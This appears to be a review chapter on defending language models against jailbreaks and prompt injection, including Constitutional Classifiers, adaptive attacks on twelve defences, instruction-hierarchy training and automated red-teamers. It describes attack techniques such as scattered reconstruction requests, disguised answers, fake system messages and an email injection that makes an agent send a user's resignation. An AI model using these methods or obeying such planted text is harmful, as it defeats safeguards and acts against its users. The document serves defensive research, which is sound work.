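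Retraining took little compute because it made one pass through 10,000 to 12,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Peng and colleagues then reset the blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. Refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, rose only slightly. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, so the classifier may do worse on other users' requests.

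The high transfer ratio measures near transfer, because every altered version used a strategy already represented in the training data. Morse code, for example, was absent from that data, which did include requests encoded in other ways. Training on five of the strategies and testing on the sixth would be a better test of far transfer.

The test attacks were also fixed sets, so nobody searched for prompts that could get past the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks around it, and Nasr and colleagues later defeated other published detectors with adaptive attacks. Before retraining, Llama Guard 2 blocked every ordinary many-shot attack, but it no longer blocked them all when the researchers added a note to each message saying the message was safe. As a language model, it tended to follow instructions in the text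 it was supposed to judge.

### From written rules to training data

Rapid Response needs an attack to learn from, whereas Constitutional Classifiers start from a constitution, a list of rules that describes permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules for chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into training data. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers then create more versions of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these changes. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and ask it to write new attacks, including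 long prompts and multi-turn conversations. They can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data.

The output classifier has to recognise a harmful answer before it is complete. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and a label $y$ that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful, training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{next}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal L_{\text{class}}\bigl(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:k})\bigr).$$

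The sum penalises wrong predictions at every token, so the classifier learns to predict from an answer's opening words whether it will be harmful. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual next-token prediction loss, which helps prevent overfitting.

Sharma and colleagues built a test set of 5,681 held-out attacks from techniques they had not used to vary the training data. Some were entirely new, and some specifically targeted systems guarded by classifiers. In automated tests on held-out jailbreaks, 86% of attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary safety training, and fewer than 5% succeeded once the researchers added the classifiers. These attacks were more novel than the altered versions in Rapid Response, but they all used the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test covered new techniques but not a new subject. The researchers also chose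 the blocking thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may have improved the result slightly.

Output classifiers performed better than input classifiers on the held-out attacks. This may be because an attacker can disguise a request, but the answer must still reveal the harmful content for the attack to work, which is the idea behind Answer-Then-Check. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the answers share more elements than the prompts do.

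Sharma and colleagues held the training data at a quarter of the usual amount and changed only how many kinds of transformation they applied to it. This isolates the effect of variety better than the WildJailbreak results do. Classifiers trained with more kinds of transformation were generally more robust. More training data and larger classifiers also improved robustness.

The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude's users, which was not a statistically significant increase. They refused harmless chemistry questions noticeably more often, and they increased computation by 23.7%.

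### Paid red-teamers and a public challenge

The human testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. These jailbreaks are especially dangerous because someone without expertise could use one at every step of a complicated process.

Sharma and colleagues first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The highest-scoring reports mostly came from rewording the questions to sound harmless or from getting very long answers that happened to satisfy the automatic grader.

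The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes its resistance much less impressive. But the prompts from this programme show how much the classifiers added to the main model's own training. On a random tenth of these prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier to the safety-trained model reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions.

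Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a week-long public challenge in February 2025, in which participants tried to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The most successful techniques included encodings, role play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, all of which were already familiar.

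Anthropic notes that an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain them if it found a weakness.

### A new design for new attacks

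In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of attack that beat the first generation of classifiers in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through innocent material, such as a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble them. In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemical ingredients as food flavourings.

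Retraining alone may not fix output obfuscation. A classifier that receives only the answer cannot identify what "food flavourings" stands for, however many examples it has trained on. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

The attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but two of these attacks reduced its score to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

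The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the original pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers had a smaller classifier check everything first and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. At each token it calculates

$$p=\sigma(W^\top\psi+b),$$

where $\psi$ contains the main model's activations, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The main model has already computed its activations, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to make the final decision. The combination works better than either alone, since their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

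Red-teamers attacked each version. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | User traffic refused | Added computation, first generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
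| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three later systems together provide stronger evidence for the exchange design. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first generation's rate, although the bounties and questions changed between some of the tests.

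Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. The paid red-teamers had not found one for the two-classifier version either, but outside experts found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The final test is therefore only limited evidence that the final system has no universal jailbreak.

The improvements in computation and mistaken refusals are clearer. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to computation and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87% from the original system. The baseline for that 87% is the 0.38% rate reported in 2025. The first-generation system in the newer comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the new rate is about a third lower than that.

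### Covering attacks in advance or learning from the first

Peng and colleagues argue that developers should rely less on anticipating every attack and more on responding quickly to new ones. A decade of research has made limited progress towards making image classifiers fully robust, and attackers have broken some defences for language models within hours of release. If some attacks will always get through, developers can still shorten the time each one works. Their experiments suggest that a single example of an attack can be enough to block close variants.

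Someone has to notice that example before the attack does serious harm. A jailbreak remains usable until the developer has detected it and retrained the classifier, and Rapid Response speeds up only the retraining. If detection takes a month, cutting the retraining time from a week to a day shortens the exposure by about a sixth. The benchmark assumes the developer can recognise harmful answers after the main model has sent them, for example through slower checks or human review.

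Peng and colleagues also say that the method suits harms that build up over many exchanges. It is much less suitable where a single answer could do great damage, because retraining after that answer would be too late. They hope that most people who discover jailbreaks will be well-meaning and will use the same techniques as criminals. But people who profit from an attack have a strong reason to keep it secret. Mascellino reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026) that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

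Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Their report led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended everyone's access to the model. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

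This attack came from researchers at a partner company and gave access only to abilities that weaker models already had, so the delay probably did little harm. The 99% figure covers the specific technique in the report and is weak evidence of transfer to other attacks. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. If each rapid response has that effect, repeated ones could make a model steadily less useful.

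Some attacks may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity allows a higher rating when an attack exploits a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch. Output obfuscation posed a similar difficulty, because it led Anthropic to change the design of its classifiers.

Covering attacks in advance does seem to stop many that are built from known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a test that automatically recombined known jailbreak techniques and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The test found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for less than $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI also warned that skilled attackers who learned from their results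 could do better.

Britain's AI Security Institute has had more success against strong defences. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though some now take much longer to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months.

That extra time helps a developer respond quickly, because an attacker who has to make many attempts is more likely to trigger a classifier and be noticed. Anthropic now plans round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report jailbreaks, and OpenAI uses its own cycle of finding attacks and retraining for its agents. Advance coverage and rapid response therefore work better together than alone. They offer less protection against someone who develops an attack elsewhere and gets past the classifiers on the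 first attempt, since that person leaves no record of blocked requests.

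## Twelve defences retested by attackers who adapted to them

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from the people who built the defence, and many were measured on fixed lists of attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a much harsher test of twelve existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most. One of the researchers, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped to build one of the defences.

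### One loop and four kinds of attacker

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores them by how the defended model responds, selects the most promising and uses them to update the next proposals. The study used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to choose which tokens to change, as GCG does. The researchers found these unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence.
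- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. For each target it ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and the best attempt in each session determined the reward.
- Search keeps a pool of past attacks and has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite the better ones. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10. The search could query the defended model up to 800 times per scenario.
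- People write attacks by hand and learn from what happens.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to work best. In the reinforcement learning attacks, the attacking model also received the methodology section of the paper describing the defence.

The researchers assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work that would take. This assumption is normal in computer security, where a good cipher is safe because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors only delays an attacker. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, since automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit the scoring. Against one defence, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times until the model echoed it.

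### Three defences trained on known attacks

Three of the twelve defences fine-tune the main model on examples of attacks, so they are the most direct test of transfer.

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) designed *StruQ* to make a model treat instructions and data differently. Special tokens mark where the developer's instructions end and the data begins, and a filter removes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary tasks, some with an extra instruction planted in the data, and taught it to ignore the extra instruction. After this training, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, but they warned that the system was not yet fully secure. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make StruQ print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task, and the attacker succeeded in every case they tried.

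Meta SecAlign uses a similar separation but trains on pairs of answers. For *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues took an instruction from one ordinary task and planted it in the data of another, such as a question about the origins of yoga in a request for a recipe. Let $x$ be the resulting prompt, $y_w$ an answer to the real request and $y_l$ an answer to the planted one. With $\pi_0$ as the original model, training minimises

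$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely, and the planted answer less likely, than in the original model.

An earlier version of the method always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. Models trained this way learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. Position had become what Thorndike and Woodworth called an identical element, a feature shared by the training and the new situation. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained this way completed 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. When the researchers moved about half of the planted instructions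 to the beginning, it completed 84.5%.

With the corrected version, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, although the training examples contained no tool use. Nasr and colleagues then ran their search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in 96% of them.

The trained defences probably failed because the new attacks looked quite unlike the training examples. Nine tenths of Meta SecAlign's training examples contained an unrelated instruction inserted into the data, and the rest imitated a finished exchange followed by a new request. The automated attackers beat the trained defences mostly by imitating messages from the system that runs the model. A model that had learned the general principle of not following instructions in the data should have ignored these too, so the theory of identical elements explains the failure better.

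Circuit breakers, the third trained defence, disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful output, so the wording of an attack should matter less. The reinforcement learning attacker still succeeded on 100% of its HarmBench requests. If different jailbreaks do share features inside a model, this training didn't capture enough of them to stop an attacker that could keep trying.

### The other nine defences

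The remaining defences add text to the prompt, scan for attacks, or set a trap for them.

| Defence | Method | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% success |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 96% to 98% success |
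| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan for attacks with a classifier | 90% to 94% success |
| PIGuard | Scans for attacks with a classifier | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Attacker switched the model to another task, with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

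PIGuard had a better result, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo tasks with PIGuard in front of it, compared with 74% without it. Most of these classifiers are small models trained on known attacks, and the study didn't include a system like Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The search attack also received the classifier's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, which few real attackers could see.

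### More than 500 human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote prompt injections, watched the agent respond and tried again. Shorter successful attacks earned more points. On 29 scenarios attacked by both the contestants and the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29.

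The comparison is uneven because hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search did better than the other two. The contestants' advantage therefore came largely from their number and variety, and a widely used model also faces many varied attackers.

The contest also gave a rough measure of average protection. For several defences, contestants attacked the same task with and without the defence, and didn't know that a defence might be present. MELON lowered the share of submissions that succeeded for five of six models, including a fall from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. Protect AI's classifier didn't lower the share for any model, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning it rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. Contestants may have reused attacks that had already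 worked on the undefended model, so this doesn't prove that the classifier made the model more vulnerable. Each comparison also covers only one scenario. In these tests, MELON protected much better than Protect AI's classifier against typical human attempts, though both failed against a determined attacker.

### Did nothing transfer?

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that Meta SecAlign offers "essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries". Whether they are right depends on which kind of transfer is meant.

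Average-case security depends on how often a typical new attack succeeds, and worst-case security depends on the most effective attack that anyone can find. As in the phishing drills, the two can differ widely. Training can make almost every attack less likely to succeed and still leave one that works every time. An unlimited attacker would find that attack both before and after training, so the transfer ratio would be zero even if the training had stopped 99% of new attacks. A 100% success rate after unlimited search therefore shows that the defence lacks worst-case security, but it does not measure how much protection carried over on average.

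Real attackers' budgets put them somewhere between these two measures. The developers' own tests of StruQ and Meta SecAlign included GCG, and StruQ's also included TAP, which explores a tree of rewritten prompts. Neither training set contained these attacks.

| Defence | New attack | Success before and after training | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | TAP | 97%, 9% | At least 0.91 |
| StruQ | GCG | 97%, 58% | At least 0.40 |
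| Meta SecAlign | GCG | 98.1%, 47.1% | 0.52 |
| Meta SecAlign | Nasr and colleagues' search | 100%, 96% | 0.05 |

The ratios for StruQ are minimums because they are calculated as if training had stopped the known attacks completely. For Meta SecAlign, each experiment's own static attacks count as the trained attacks. Their success rate fell from 95.7% to 0.5% in the GCG test and from 35% to 5% in the search test.

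Some transfer occurred even in the last row's experiment. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success was 14 for the original Llama model and 37 for Meta SecAlign. If every query had the same chance of success, those medians would correspond to success rates of about 4.8% and 1.9% per query, a fall of 62%. Dividing that by the fall on static attacks gives a per-query transfer ratio of about 0.7, compared with 0.05 when the attacker has 800 queries. The per-query ratio is rough because the search uses the results of earlier queries and the medians leave out the scenarios where it failed.

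So some protection did transfer, and the claim that such training doesn't generalise is too strong for the average case. The claim is much better supported as a judgement about security, because attackers defeated Meta SecAlign with a limited budget, and 37 queries is very little work for an automated attacker.

### What average-case protection is worth

If a tenth of attackers ran a search like this one and the rest copied a known attack, Meta SecAlign would cut the share of attacks that succeed from 41.5% to 14.1%, a fall of two thirds, based on the success rates from the search test. If half of attackers ran a search, the share would fall from 67.5% to 50.5%, a fall of a quarter. The benefit would also shrink over time, because people whose copied attacks stopped working would have a reason to switch to searching.

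Switching is easier for some attackers than others. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks optimised on small open models didn't work on OpenAI's GPT-5, while TAP attacks developed against GPT-5 itself succeeded about 5% of the time. An attacker therefore has to practise on the target model, which costs money and gives the developer a chance to notice. But Meta SecAlign's parameters are public, so anyone can practise on it unobserved.

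Strong attacks are also becoming easier to develop. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms. The best one succeeded on 100% of tests against Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

The value of partial protection also depends on how much harm one success can do. Blocking two thirds of injections that make a shopping assistant favour a product would prevent about two thirds of the damage, but it would be much less reassuring where a single success could reveal a company's passwords. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers help stop unsophisticated attacks. They object to presenting a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks as evidence of robustness, and their results strongly support that objection. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted every static attack in their test, but the search still succeeded in 75%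 of scenarios.

### Defences tested against adaptive attackers since

Several later defences have been tested against adaptive attackers, usually by their own developers. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report one of the best results, from training a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to resist prompt injections. Their attacker watches the agent and can plant further injections during the same task.

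Training on fixed attack templates lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%. The success rate of adaptive attacks fell proportionally less, from 41.3% to 31.0%, a transfer ratio of 0.40. The full method trains the attacker and defender against current and earlier versions of each other, then fine-tunes the defender on examples of stronger models completing tasks safely under attack. After this training, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the model completed more of its tasks.

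In a further experiment, the researchers separated the two stages. They kept the stronger models and the number of examples the same, and changed only the starting model and the attacks they used when collecting the examples.

| Starting model | Attacks used to collect examples | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed | 15.0% |
| Original | Trained attackers | 6.0% |
| Trained against an attacker | Fixed | 9.0% |
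| Trained against an attacker | Trained attackers | 0.25% |

Training against attacks that adapted during training helped at both stages, as it did with image classifiers. The protection also held when Zhang and colleagues kept training an attacker against the finished defence. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. But that attacker had the same base model as the defender and had already trained alongside it, and a defence can adapt to one family of attackers much as it can to a fixed list of attacks. On a separate benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, the success rate fell only from 37.4% to 14.1%.

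A jailbreak defence by Wen and colleagues has a similar limit. *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that training against an evolving attacker cut the success rate of single-message attacks from 36.5% to 2.3%, but cut that of multi-message attacks only from 94.9% to 85.4%, a transfer ratio of about 0.11.

Google DeepMind ran a stronger test in November 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents search for injections, sharing notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The researchers switched off the safeguards around the Gemini models, so the results reflect the models' own resistance. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

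| Model attacked | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have looked perfectly secure in a test that used only the weaker attacker. It is still far more resistant than the older models, so a few dozen queries are no longer enough to cause a worst-case failure in every model. Most of the planted actions were harmless in themselves, so these rates may be higher than they would be for obviously malicious actions.

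In Zhang and colleagues' CoER work, the attacker succeeded only 0.42% of the time against GLM-5.2, but Google's agents beat that model's successor in 99 of 100 scenarios. The tasks and model versions differ, but a low success rate for one attacker evidently doesn't guarantee that a stronger one will also fail.

Attackers also benefit from transfer. Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no stock of known strategies and succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries. Its success rate rose to 95% when it could record strategies that worked and reuse them in later scenarios.

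An attack can also fail because it was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the models tested because it never received a reward to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. Earlier work on image classifiers supports this caution. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests of their own.

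Some of the most durable protection doesn't depend on training the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because injections could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios. Fixing the plan first protects against new attacks as much as old ones, but only for tasks that an agent can plan without reading the data.

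## OpenAI's agents trained against an automated attacker

A defence becomes a fixed target for attackers once its training ends. OpenAI tries to avoid this by training one language model to attack its other models, then training those models on the attacks the first one finds. The work focuses on prompt injection because OpenAI's agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers can write.

### The instruction hierarchy

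OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is a rule for how a model should choose between instructions from different sources. Instructions in the system message, which OpenAI writes, come first, followed by those of the developer who built the application and then the user's. Anything a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, comes last.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule with sets. Let $A_0$ contain every possible answer, and let $S_i$ contain the answers that satisfy source $i$, counting down from the system message. The answers still allowed after source $i$ are

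$$A_i=A_{i-1}\cap S_i,$$

unless the two sets have no answer in common. In that case $A_i=A_{i-1}$, and the model ignores the conflicting instruction.

Suppose the system message forbids the model from revealing a PIN. The model can still answer in French if the user asks, but it ignores a request for the PIN because that conflicts with the system message.

This is the kind of general principle Judd had in mind, since it applies to a planted instruction whatever its wording. Guo and colleagues tried to teach it with very simple tasks. A higher-priority message might tell the model to include the word "kiwi" in every answer, to write only in a certain data format, or to keep a PIN secret. Harder tasks combine two to six of the 19 constraints of this kind. Other tasks require the model to find something in a message and report it in a strict format. In the last group, an attacker has reworded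 harmless requests to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them.

Because the tasks are easy, a failure usually means the model obeyed the wrong source. A short program can also check the answers, which avoids rewarding the model for a judge's mistakes. In one example, a language model used as the judge scored the attacker as the winner even though the defending model had followed its original instructions exactly.

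During training, a second model without safety training writes the conflicting message. It tries each draft on the current version of the defending model, sees whether the answer passed, and revises the draft until its budget runs out. Reinforcement learning then rewards the defending model for following the higher-priority instructions. The attacker's parameters stay fixed, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a defending model that keeps improving.

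### From PINs to prompt injections

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way and compared it with the original model. This isolates the effect of the training better than comparing two different commercial models. The table shows how often each version failed on tests that differed from the training tasks.

| Test | Original | Trained | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 56% | 0% | 100% |
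| Developer's instructions against user's | 17% | 5% | 71% |
| System's instructions against user's | 16% | 5% | 69% |
| Hand-written conflicts from RealGuardrails, an academic test | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 12% | 9% | 25% |
| System's instructions against developer's | 14% | 14% | 0% |

The failure rate on the trained attacks cannot have fallen by more than 100%, so the last column is also a minimum for each transfer ratio. The results differ widely between the two tests that include prompt injections. OpenAI's set contains automatically generated attacks, which may be more similar to the attacks used in training.

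The training also helped with harmful requests, although it contained none. With a written safety policy in the system message, the trained model gave unsafe answers 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original. Shared wording can't easily explain this improvement, because keeping a PIN secret and refusing a dangerous request have little in common on the surface. But GPT-5 Mini already resisted 84.1% of attacks on average before the training, and 94.1% after it, so the training may have strengthened a rule that the model had partly learned.

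The harmless requests mattered here, as they did for WildJailbreak. When the researchers left them out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. The full training also made the model's answers to ordinary chat requests somewhat worse. They beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady.

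Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The prize for each task grew by $30 for every person who took it on, and the successful attackers shared it. Participants broke the original model in 36.2% of their assignments. They broke the trained model in 11.7%, despite making more attempts against it. That rate fell to 7.1% when a second model checked the answers. The tasks came from the training, so these results measure transfer to human attackers but not to new tasks.

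Most tasks had 17 people working on them. If each had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because some tasks were harder than others. Still, a model that has become much better at resisting a single attacker can remain vulnerable when many people try.

The researchers also trained an attacker against the finished model, with its parameters fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training, though checking the answers slowed the rise.

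### Finding attacks before outsiders do

OpenAI had already begun to retrain a commercial agent on newly discovered attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes the agent, which clicks and types in the user's web browser. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection and retry several times before submitting it.

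In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email while doing this, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

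When the automated attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the agent on it, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. After one such discovery, OpenAI released the retrained agent to all Atlas users and changed the safeguards around it. The process resembles Rapid Response, except that the developer's own attacker supplies the first example, so nobody has to suffer the attack first. OpenAI can also include techniques it sees real attackers using.

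OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before and after the update. Its post is therefore evidence that the loop can find new attacks, but it doesn't show how well the update worked against attacks the loop hadn't found. OpenAI writes that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. The company says it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly.

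### Self-play

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which describes earlier research, says automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. Training the attacker and the defenders together is meant to prevent this, because a strategy stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained in this way. The researchers include Milad Nasr, who led the retest of the twelve defences. They started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. They call the attacker's training the largest documented safety training run.

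In each round, one of several defending models gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. The researchers choose a place where an attacker could plausibly plant text, such as an email or a search result, and a goal for the attack, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it. Once GPT-Red submits a final version, the defender continues its task with the injection in place.

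GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection achieves the goal without breaking the limits on what it may alter. The defender earns a reward for resisting the injection and completing the user's task. This discourages over-refusal, because a defender that stopped working would earn little reward. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths pushed it to look for each one's particular weakness. Many attacks that had worked on one of nine defenders failed when the researchers tried them on the other eight. This supports using a varied set of defenders, much as Schmidt and Bjork would support varied practice.

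A smaller experiment compared three attackers that produced the training attacks. Two had fixed parameters, and only one of those could query the defender. The third learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. Image classifiers also needed attacks computed during training to become robust.

Researchers outside OpenAI have tried a similar approach. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker on single messages and then on conversations, then alternates between updating the attacker and the defender. Its defenders did better than the comparison models on safety benchmarks.

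### How strong the attacker is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the public prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the security company Gray Swan. GPT-Red had been trained on different scenarios. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement of the project, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

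Part of that lead comes from being able to query the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

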